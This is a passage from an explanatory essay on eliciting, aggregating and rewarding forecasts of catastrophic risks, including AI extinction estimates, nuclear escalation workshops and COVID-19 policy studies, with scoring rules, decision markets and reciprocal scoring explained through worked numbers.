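The most direct method is to ask for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without. Officials already reason this way. Kwong and colleagues quote Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, on why Washington hesitated to send long-range weapons to Ukraine. He thought even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use would be extremely serious. Readers can calculate both the absolute increase (10 percentage points) and the relative risk (3) from these two numbers.

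Rounding can hide a policy's effect on a small risk. A forecaster who rounds to whole percentages and answers "2% without the policy, 1% with it" might believe that the policy does almost nothing (1.5% and just under 1.5%) or that it cuts the risk by about 80% (just under 2.5% and 0.5%). Some people round all the way down to zero. Between 3% and 6% of the answers to four extinction questions in the 2022 tournament were exactly zero, and most of these came from superforecasters. If a forecaster puts the risk at zero without a policy, no policy can lower it, and her relative risk is zero divided by zero.

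An organiser can instead ask by what proportion the policy would change the risk. The forecaster then doesn't have to settle the level of danger, and small effects aren't lost in rounding. The wording needs care, because "reduces a 5% risk by 2%" could mean a new risk of 4.9% or 3%. An ordinary average of the answers can also mislead. If one forecaster thinks a policy would halve the risk and another thinks it would double it, their relative risks are 0.5 and 2. The ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the policy look harmful, although the two views are exact opposites. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives 1, or no effect.

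The choice between differences and ratios also affects how far apart two groups appear to be. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) includes an example. At the start of the tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio had fallen only from twelve to about eight. Karger also warns that news during those months could have moved the experts.

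For very small risks, organisers sometimes ask for a number X such that the chance is "1 in X". People often call this odds, although it is a probability. This format lets forecasters distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 without counting zeros after a decimal point. But larger numbers mean smaller risks, so averaging them can greatly understate the risk. If one person answers 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000,000, averaging the two Xs gives a risk of about 1 in 500,000, whereas averaging the two probabilities gives about 1 in 20.

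### The public's estimates of extinction

The answer format may affect forecasts of small probabilities more than the forecasters' knowledge does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the questions it had put to experts and superforecasters in a tournament. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

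The institute then went back to the same pool of people. It showed them ten events with known or roughly known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to give their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. These were 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller, respectively, than the earlier medians.

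With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government would have good reason to make AI safety a central concern if the chance were 2%, but almost none if it were 1 in 30 million.

Neither figure can be taken as what the public believes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase, when an interviewer asked her about the chance of extinction by AI, she called herself an optimist and suggested about 15%. But the rare examples may also have lowered the public's answers. When the institute removed the rarest ones and repeated the survey, several people chose the lowest number on the new list, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". If so, their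 answers are not probabilities that anyone should use in a cost-benefit calculation.

The survey changed both the format and the examples, so its results cannot show which change mattered more. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested testing each change separately. One group would see the same rare events with their chances written as percentages, and another would answer "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

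By the 2024 interview, the institute had also not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by only a factor of 1,000, their 0.38% for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

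### Remedies for small probabilities

When psychologists asked people to estimate the chances of unlikely everyday hazards as either "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", the estimates differed greatly between the two formats. Showing people the chances of other hazards for comparison did not reduce this difference. It did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and it changed estimates for likelier events less. Comparison risks may therefore be worth including, but the choice of format still matters.

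Karger tried the method on Rodriguez during their interview. She first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting in the United States was below 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. This was only one person answering one question, and the lightning figure happened to be closer to the truth than her first guess. A comparison with winning a lottery might have moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

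Most errors with rare events, however, are overestimates. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies that found this. One explanation is an "end-of-scale effect". When the true probability is close to zero, there is much more room to guess too high than too low, so even random errors raise the average estimate. A researcher can correct for this by recalibration, comparing a forecaster's past probabilities with what happened and adjusting her later ones. If events to which she gave 5% occurred 2% of the time, the researcher would change her next 5% to 2%.

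Correcting a forecaster's small probabilities requires a long track record. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, there would still be about a 5% chance that none happened, so the record is only fairly strong evidence that her estimates are too high. For estimates of 1 in a million, the same test would take about 3 million questions.

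Karger therefore wants to start with risks whose rates are known and work up from there. A researcher could first ask for the chance that lightning kills a person this year, which can be estimated from records, and then for the same chance fifty years from now, when technology may have changed it. Each question would depend a little less on records than the one before. If a method works well on the early questions, there is more reason to use it for extinction, although applying it to an event with no past cases is still a large extrapolation.

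The institute named better ways to elicit low probabilities as one of five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Its collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on the subject in 2024. Karger said some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part and he did not know whether the result would last. The institute does not appear to have published the full results.

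Survey researchers have also tested different answer formats. In one experiment on health risks, some people typed a number, some marked a line from 0% to 100%, and others used a line with a magnifier that opened when they clicked on it. Fewer people answered exactly 0%, 50% or 100% with either line than by typing, especially among those less comfortable with numbers. Fewer zeros would help with the conditional questions above, but the answers that replace them may still be off by more than a factor of ten.

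### A chain of steps to nuclear war

Another way to avoid tiny numbers is to split a catastrophe into steps, ask for the chance of each step given the ones before, and multiply. Each answer is then a more familiar size, and forecasters have to think about how the catastrophe would come about. But differences between forecasters multiply too. If one forecaster gives 10% to each of five steps and another gives 1%, their tenfold difference at each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the final estimates, which are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion.

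A forecaster who considers only one path to a disaster leaves out the probability of every other path, so her total is too low. Another mistake is to estimate the probability of a later step in a chain as if the earlier steps had not happened. A country is very unlikely to fire a nuclear weapon this month, but it is much more likely to do so after its rival has fired one. If the rival's strike is an earlier step in the chain, the forecaster should use the second, larger probability.

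Kwong and colleagues used this method in three one-day workshops in 2024, on US crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop brought together 12 to 14 people, including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Two people attended more than one workshop, so 36 participants produced 39 sets of answers. Everyone considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. In one, the United States and South Korea announce that they will station American nuclear warheads in the South. North Korea fires at their aircraft, a retaliatory strike kills 12 of its soldiers, and North Korean missiles then kill 13 people at an air base.

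From there the crisis could escalate through five thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants had to estimate the chance of moving from each level to the next. They could also estimate the chance of skipping levels, such as going straight from the opening crisis to a nuclear alert. They discussed the possible routes but kept their numbers private so that nobody would copy anyone else's.

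The results differed by many orders of magnitude, even when the organisers set aside the highest and lowest 15% of answers. In one Chinese scenario, one participant's answers implied about a 1 in 11 chance that the crisis would end in an attack on an American state, while another's implied a chance of roughly 1 in 10^21. Because the disagreement was so wide, the organisers could not tell whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with China, or whether any kind of scenario was worse than another.

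Some of this spread means little. Kwong and colleagues doubt that 1 in 10 billion really differs from 1 in a million billion, because both amount to ruling the event out. But they think 1 in 100,000 differs meaningfully from 1 in 10 billion, because five steps with a 10% chance each give the first figure, five with a 1% chance each give the second, and skilled forecasters can usually tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance.

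In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.02% (1 in 5,000) to 0.000000005% (1 in 20 billion). The highest was four million times the lowest, which Kwong and colleagues round to seven orders of magnitude. Since all eight were skilled, a lack of forecasting ability alone does not explain the range.

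Asking about each step separately showed that participants disagreed about escalation because they expected wars to escalate by different routes. There are 16 possible routes from the opening crisis to an attack on an American state. In discussion, participants stressed how hard it was to foresee which one a war would take, but their forecasts were much more confident. On average, they gave a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow the route they each thought most likely. In every scenario, participants were split between five to eight different favourites. In one North Korean case, one participant was 99.999% sure that an attack on an American state would come with no steps in between, while another was certain that the war would pass through every threshold in order.

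Participants disagreed less about what would follow the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two-thirds of cases, their answers implied that the war would most probably stop at the adversary's regional use and that each further level was less likely. They were split on whether the original dispute would still matter after the first use. One participant expected the four North Korean crises to unfold differently up to that point and identically afterwards, and another expected almost the reverse. Participants' fields of expertise had no bearing on how dangerous they thought the crises were.

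Kwong and colleagues' conclusion that the uncertainty comes from escalation itself and not from the method is only partly convincing. Some participants struggled with conditional probability even after practising it. The organisers required estimates for the ladder but not for the jumps, which they admit may have biased people towards an orderly climb. They also regret giving each workshop a different pair of countries, because differences between the workshops could have come from either the crises or the people. Still, it would be hard to blame the disagreement about routes on multiplication alone, because a participant who expects a sudden strike is imagining a different war from one who expects a slow climb.

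The organisers also used the chain to compare where prevention would help most. For each participant, they calculated how much the chance of an attack on an American state would fall if one of the steps became 1% less likely. In their model this depends on the share of the danger that passes through the step, so participants can agree on it even if their estimates of the total danger differ a million-fold. The rankings were fairly consistent across the workshops. The most valuable steps to block were the late ones: from an alert to regional use, from regional use to American use, and from American use to an attack on an American state.

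Participants often could not think of a practical way to block the step that mattered most by their own estimates, and they tended to recommend what they would have recommended before the exercise. Their answers did point to one neglected opportunity, which is preventing nuclear alerts early in a crisis. This may be more feasible than stopping a nuclear war halfway. If the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, participants estimated a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 more people would have died by then.

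Governments will keep using such numbers whatever their quality. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence estimated in 2022 a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Kwong and colleagues advise leaders given such a forecast to ask for the range of individual estimates, and to ask each adviser which route to escalation they have in mind. If advisers agree on 50% for incompatible reasons, they know less than their agreement implies.

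### Checking that the answers agree

An organiser who cannot check a forecast against events can still check it against the forecaster's other answers. Consistent answers satisfy the averaging formula for the baseline risk:

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so the first term alone cannot exceed the baseline. Dividing by P(C | A) gives an upper limit on the chance of the condition:

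P(A) ≤ P(C) / P(C | A)

Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk of an epidemic at 2%, and the risk if the government repeals its screening law at 8%. These numbers are consistent only if the chance of repeal is at most 2 / 8, or 25%. If she thinks repeal is 40% likely, the repeal scenario alone contributes 0.4 × 8%, or 3.2%, which is more than her overall risk. She has to change at least one of the three numbers. If she lowers the chance of repeal to 20% and keeps the other two, her numbers imply a risk of 0.5% if the law stays.

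The limit is useful only for conditions that raise the risk. A good policy lowers it, so P(C) / P(C | A) is greater than 1, a limit that every probability meets. The organiser should then apply the same formula to the world without the policy. If the baseline is 4.5% and the risk without the policy is 5%, the chance that the policy fails to pass is at most 90%, so its chance of adoption is at least 10%.

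All the answers must refer to the same outcome and deadline, and they must be evidential forecasts, not causal ones. If the answers conflict, the organiser should show the forecaster the conflict and let her decide which number to change. She may have misread the condition, or given a baseline out of habit without considering how likely repeal was. Consistent answers can still all be wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives zero for everything except the chance of repeal would pass the test.

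### Why group medians can break the law

Organisers usually publish the median answer to each question. These medians can contradict each other even if every forecaster is consistent, as in this invented group of three:

| | Chance of repeal | Risk with repeal | Risk without repeal | Baseline risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Ben | 50% | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Cara | 50% | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
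| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |

Each person's baseline follows from his or her other answers, but the median baseline does not follow from the other medians. A 50% chance of repeal, with a risk of 10% if repeal happens and 1% if it doesn't, implies a baseline of 5.5%, while the median baseline is 1.9%. By the formula above, a 1.9% baseline and a 10% risk under repeal would limit the chance of repeal to at most 19%. The medians are inconsistent because they come from different people. Ana thinks repeal is dangerous but unlikely, and Ben thinks it is likely but not very dangerous, so both have low baselines. The median chance of repeal is Ben's and the median risk under repeal is Ana's, and only Cara holds both views.

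The same thing may have happened in the 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster put human extinction by 2100 at 1%. Figures in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement give the superforecasters' medians as 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, which add up to less than half of the 1%. The superforecasters may have seen other dangers, or each person's numbers may have added up while the medians did not, but we can't tell from the medians alone.

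Taking ordinary averages separately for each column does not solve the problem. In the table, the average chance of repeal is 36.7%, and the average risk is 7.3% with repeal and 1% without it. Together these imply a baseline of 3.3%, but the average baseline is 3.0%. To make the group's numbers consistent, the organiser has to average the chance that repeal and an epidemic both happen, which is 1%, 1% and 5% for the three forecasters, or 2.3% on average. Dividing this by the average chance of repeal gives a group risk of 6.4% with repeal, which combines with the 1% risk without repeal to give the correct baseline of 3.0%.

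Averaging gives this consistency but lets a few people dominate the result. If 99 forecasters put a risk at 1 in a million and one puts it at 10%, the average is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times what almost everyone believes. Kwong and colleagues mostly used medians for this reason. Medians have also done well on resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

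An organiser can avoid most of the confusion when summarising a policy's effect by calculating each forecaster's relative risk first and then taking the median. Suppose three forecasters think that a policy would lower a risk from 10% to 2%, from 4% to 3%, and from 2% to 1.8%. The median risk is 4% without the policy and 2% with it, so the policy seems to halve the risk. But the three relative risks are 0.2, 0.75 and 0.9, and the median of 0.75 is a cut of only a quarter.

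## Rewarding forecasts that may never be settled

Even a good method of averaging cannot make up for careless forecasts, so tournaments usually pay people for accuracy. This is hard to do when the forecast is about the risk of a catastrophe under a particular policy. The government may never adopt the policy, the outcome may be decades away, and after an extinction no one would be alive to pay or be paid.

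### Proper scoring rules

A common way to pay for accuracy is the quadratic score. The outcome counts as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, and the organiser subtracts a penalty from 1:

Score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 5%. If she reports 5%, her penalty is 0.9025 if the catastrophe happens and 0.0025 if it does not, so her expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025, or 0.0475. Reporting either 10% or 0% would raise it to 0.05. For a belief q and a report p, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She controls only the last term, which is zero when she reports what she believes.

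In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A flat fee of $5 is proper because lying gains nothing, but it gives nobody a reason to think hard. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 5% would expect to lose 0.095 by reporting 5% and only 0.05 by reporting zero.

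The quadratic score gives forecasters little reward for estimating small risks carefully. A forecaster who believes that a risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports zero expects to lose only a millionth of the top score, or a tenth of a cent if the top score pays $1,000. Under a logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster who reports zero faces an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

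A conditional question is void if its condition never comes true, and the organiser then pays nothing. This rule gives a forecaster with no influence over the policy no reason to lie, because her forecast affects her payment only when the condition holds, but it does shrink the expected reward. If a policy has a 10% chance of adoption and the outcome will be known in twenty years, a $1,000 prize is worth about $38 today at 5% interest.

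The organiser can settle a question about extinction only if people survive, in which case the right answer was zero. A forecaster who cares about her score should therefore report zero, however likely she thinks extinction is.

### When the forecast helps to choose the policy

Voiding causes a different problem when a government uses the forecasts to choose a policy. Suppose it will adopt whichever of two policies has the lower forecast risk. The current forecasts in a decision market are 4% under policy A, which is correct, and 10% under policy B, where the true risk is 5%. Each trader earns the score of her own forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced. The last trader knows both true risks.

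| Her forecasts | Policy adopted | Her expected gain | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4%, B 5% (honest) | A | 0 | 4% |
| A 4%, B 3.9% | B | 0.0024 | 5% |
| A 5.1%, B 5% | B | 0.0025 | 5% |

If she corrects B to 5%, the government still adopts A, the market voids her correction, and she earns nothing. If she reports 3.9% instead, the government adopts B. She then loses about 0.1135 points if the catastrophe happens and gains about 0.0085 if it does not, for an expected gain of 0.0024. If each point is worth $1 million, she would expect to make about $2,400 by raising the country's risk from 4% to 5%.

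She can do slightly better by telling the truth about B and exaggerating the danger of A. Once the government rejects A, her forecast for it is void, so she isn't penalized for the lie, and only her honest forecast for B can be checked. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives a similar example in which a manager chooses between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. She can profit from her knowledge of A only if the manager hires A, so she pretends that B is incompetent.

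The trader in these examples has no stake in the policies. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), the computer scientist Craig Boutilier considers experts who do, and proposes compensating them for what they lose when an honest forecast leads to a decision they dislike. The decision-maker would need to know how much they stood to lose, and a company reporting the risk of its own product to a regulator has an incentive to exaggerate its potential loss. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) adds that a decision-maker who is free to design the approval rule creates the conflict herself, because the rule that serves her best also removes the incentive to report honestly.

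Both lies in the table require a forecaster who can change the decision. One member of a panel of 100 can rarely do that if the government uses the median forecast, so these lies are less of a worry for large surveys than for markets.

### What the theorems allow

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best choice for every trader in a decision market. They also found that even a single expert can have an incentive to misreport. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) illustrates this with two actions that have a 50% and a 25% chance of producing the result the decision-maker wants. An honest expert expects a logarithmic score of −0.69 if the decision-maker takes the better action and −0.56 if she takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict. The expert therefore has a reason to steer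 her towards the worse action.

This bias does less harm when catastrophes are rare. When the risks are below 50%, the smaller one is easier to predict, so a lone expert paid for accuracy would favour the safer policy. Traders in a market, however, earn money by correcting errors, so they prefer the policy that the market has misjudged most. If a government promises to follow such a market, somebody may profit from misleading it.

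Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder prove that honest forecasting is strictly best only if every available action has some chance of being taken. The organisers then divide each score by the probability that the decision-maker gave to the action taken. Suppose the government adopts the policy with the lower forecast 95% of the time and the other policy 5% of the time. The organisers multiply a score on the less likely policy by 20, which exactly offsets its 5% chance of being counted. Correcting B to 5% now earns 0.05 × 20 × 0.0025, or 0.0025, while reporting 3.9% still earns only 0.0024. Exaggerating the danger of A no longer helps the forecaster either, because the government might adopt A and the forecast would then be scored against the outcome.

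Hanson also uses dice, to avoid confusing a policy's effect with the news of its adoption, but here their purpose is to keep forecasters honest. In this example they would raise the country's average risk only from 4% to 4.05%. But one time in twenty, a government would have to enact a law it believed to be more dangerous. Chen and colleagues call deliberately choosing the worse option "simply not credible behavior" even for a manager hiring developers.

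Making the random choice rarer raises the organisers' greatest possible loss, which has no limit as the chance approaches zero. At 1 in 1,000, they would multiply some scores by a thousand. A sponsor with a budget of $1 million and a largest unweighted payout of $10,000 would need to give each policy at least a 1% chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a way to pass the payout risk to an insurer, but the public would still bear the risk of living under the wrong law. The theorem also doesn't rule out every deception, since someone who trades more than once can mislead other traders and profit later by correcting them.

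*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) proposes giving an expert a share in the result, which avoids having to choose the policy by dice. Suppose each share pays $1 if there is no catastrophe under whichever policy she recommends, and is worth 96 cents to her under A and 95 cents under B. If she holds a million shares, recommending B would cost her an expected $10,000. The government can offer the shares at rising prices that are the same for both policies. She will keep buying until the price passes 96 cents, which reveals her estimate for A.

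Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme of this kind can reliably elicit only the expected value of the recommended action. If the shares also reflected the law's cost and its effect on trade, the government could not work out the risk of catastrophe from their price. A country also has no share price, so officials would have to agree in advance on what counts as a good result. With several experts, the scheme must forbid short-selling because it would let someone profit from failure. An expert who thinks every policy leaves the country in grave danger can then only decline to buy shares.

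Shares that pay out on survival would pay when people are alive to collect, but the long wait would make it hard to infer the risk of extinction from their price. At 3% interest, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth about 11 cents today. A buyer who puts the risk of extinction at 1% would pay 11.1 cents for a share, and one who puts it at 6% would pay 10.5 cents. An error of 0.07 percentage points in the interest rate would change the price by the same amount.

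*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes competition instead. Two forecasters each earn their own score minus the other's, and the decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each policy. If both know that the risk is 4% under policy A and 5% under policy B, a forecaster who claims 3.9% for B gets B adopted but scores worse than her honest rival. If she exaggerates the risk of A, the decision-maker uses her rival's figure and adopts A, and she again scores worse. The decision-maker doesn't need to choose policies at random, but the forecasters still have to wait for the outcome.

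### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to pay forecasters for predicting one another, so that payment takes days whatever the question's deadline. An organiser recruits people with excellent forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Everyone estimates the outcome as things stand, and again assuming a policy takes effect immediately. The organiser then compares each person's answers with the other team's median and pays more the closer they are. If the other team's median risk is 3%, someone who answered 4% loses a little pay and someone who answered 10% loses much more.

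The method works if the best guess about the other team's answer is also the best guess about the world. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. A lazy answer is 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Any of the three numbers would win if everyone chose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too. This also assumes that everyone who does the modelling reaches the same number.

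The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose when they have to match one another without talking. For forecasts of extinction, a round number such as 1% might work just as well.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021, in an experiment with a preregistered analysis. After exclusions, 1,284 participants, recruited online, forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to the truth, and another competed for the same prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the money.

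The researchers measured errors in standard deviations of the control group's accuracy, with lower numbers meaning better forecasts. The median score was −0.52 for people paid to match the panel, −0.53 for people paid for accuracy and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the two paid groups could easily have been due to chance. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, people paid to match the panel did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61), and both groups beat the control group (−0.32). The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87 on the main measure.

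These results show that rewarding ordinary people for matching a good panel can make them work harder on questions that have plenty of public data and will be answered in less than four weeks. The reward did not make them as skilled as the panel. Their median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, while the superforecasters' was about 75,000.

### The COVID-19 policy study

The second study, in the summer of 2020, used the method on questions that nobody could settle. Two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, both on the country's current course and if it immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two bundles of policies. Everyone worked alone for the first four days and could then use a team message board. For each question they gave five figures, ranging from the 5th to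 the 95th percentile of their forecast.

The table gives the results for 2020. The middle column shows the paper's median estimates of deaths avoided, and the last column shows the group's median baseline of 285,000 minus its median forecast under each policy.

| Policy | Median estimate of deaths avoided | Difference between medians |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle: mask mandate, stay-at-home order, free masks | 48,000 | 48,812 |
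| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, vaccine prize, contact tracing | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Making and distributing free masks | 16,500 | 25,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 | 20,000 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 | 18,746 |
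| Closing universities | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The results depend heavily on how the estimates are summarized. The median estimate of the vaccine prize's effect in 2020 was zero, but subtracting one median from another gives 15,000 lives saved. The ban on gatherings of more than ten people ranks third in the middle column and sixth in the last one. Forecasters also expected the policies' effects to overlap. The separate estimates for the three parts of the short-term bundle add up to 64,750 lives saved, but the estimate for the bundle was 48,000.

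The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for the smaller set of policies they considered for 2021. They agreed less about the effects at the optimistic end of the range, where the correlation was 0.60.

Both baselines were far too low. The country reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, but the estimates of lives saved would need adjusting. If a mask mandate had cut deaths by the forecast proportion, it would have saved about 27,600 people in 2020 instead of 20,750.

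Karger and colleagues compare the ranking with later research. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings did little and that strict mask rules did more than closing schools and universities, which matches the forecasts. Other analyses found only weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters also placed near the bottom. But several studies found little evidence for stay-at-home orders, and the forecasters had ranked one first among the single policies. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than most real American orders. That may be so, but then the later studies measured a different policy, and the same caution applies where their findings match the forecasts.

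### Agreement and shared error

The teams did not talk to each other, but they drew on the same epidemiological models and the same news. If those sources are wrong, both teams will be wrong, and reciprocal scoring will still reward them for agreeing. A participant who correctly predicted 379,000 deaths would have earned a smaller bonus than one who predicted 280,000.

The paper's mathematical model makes the pressure visible. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the average with weight π, so her best report is

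Report = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) / (α + π)

If she thinks a risk is 5%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives matching them four times as much weight as the truth, she should report 1.8%. Under the model's assumption that each person's information is independent and right on average, she has no reason to expect the others to differ from her, so both parts of the formula equal her own estimate and she reports it. That assumption fails when everyone shares the same mistake.

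Karger and colleagues reply that the safeguard is to use superforecasters, who have been well calibrated on many subjects, so a participant has little reason to expect the other team to be biased. If she has found an obscure article, someone on a large opposing team has probably found it too. With 50 people who each have a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But this result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team misses the article about 60% of the time, and a single person who found it would still have to persuade enough teammates to move the median. To discourage laziness and collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the teams anonymous, judging people's written reasoning, and using more than two teams.

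In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of 19 respondents said that they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four had thought the other team might be biased. The forecasters were experienced and the experiment was friendly, with small prizes, so a 15% difference is not alarming. Larger prizes would increase the pressure to match the other team's median.

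A panel's track record is a much stronger reason to reward people for matching its forecasts of next month's oil price than its forecasts of extinction by 2100, for which nobody has a track record. Paying people to match the experts in the 2022 tournament would draw their estimates towards 6%, while paying them to match its superforecasters would draw them towards 1%, so the organiser would influence the answer by choosing the panel.

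One alternative is to score people separately on how well they predict each side's views. Karger and colleagues cite work on China policy that identified four schools of thought and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict the views of all four. This would show who understands the disagreement without forcing anyone to agree, though it would not show which school is right.

Some designs also take new information into account. Forecasters can report one after another, seeing earlier reports, until the process stops at random. Everyone except the last few earns more the closer their report is to the final one. A forecaster with unusual evidence then has a reason to explain it, because later forecasters can use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about its AI panel's verdict in 2030 also allows for new information. The answer still depends on the panel's opinion,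 but the panel will have seen what happened by then.

### Short-term proxies

An organiser can also score forecasts of an earlier event that should indicate whether the distant catastrophe has become more likely. In their 2022 programme, Karger and colleagues recommend groups of early-warning indicators that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another, so that each adds information.

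Suppose the distant outcome is an epidemic by 2045 and the policy is a law on DNA screening. The proxy is whether inspectors posing as customers can still easily buy dangerous sequences in 2029. In this invented case, forecasters give that a 60% chance without the law and a 20% chance with it. They put the risk of an epidemic at 3% if the inspectors succeed and 1% if they fail. The risk is then 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.2% without the law and 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4% with it. The reduction is the product of two differences:

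(60% − 20%) × (3% − 1%) = 0.8 percentage points

By 2029 the organiser can score the forecast of what the inspectors will find, but only under the policy that was adopted. She still cannot score the 3% and 1% estimates of epidemic risk, which depend on the inspection result. If attackers could easily make the DNA themselves, the risk might be 2.5% even when the inspectors fail, and the law's benefit would shrink to 0.2 points. The forecasters could then have overstated the benefit by a factor of four, even if their inspection forecasts were perfectly accurate.

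The calculation also assumes that the law affects epidemics only through what the inspectors measure. Suppliers might learn to recognise the inspectors' orders and refuse those while filling others, which would improve the proxy without reducing the danger. An organiser can reduce this risk by using several proxies that suppliers can't easily game in the same way, such as surprise inspections, arrests and the prices of illicit DNA.

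For AI, short-term questions closely linked to the distant risk seem hard to find. Even one of the best from the institute's adversarial collaboration was expected to narrow the disagreement only slightly. Scoring people on such a question may show who forecasts well in the short run, but it gives them little reason to forecast the distant risk accurately.

Proxies can also solve the problem of voided forecasts if the organiser can observe the proxies for every policy. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) shows that forecasters can then earn their scores whichever policy the decision-maker adopts, so she can simply choose the best one. For example, a government could try two customer-screening rules on a few suppliers each, pay for accurate forecasts of both trials, and then decide. Such a trial is practical for screening rules but much harder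 to arrange for an arms treaty, because two rival powers cannot sign it in one region and refuse it in another.

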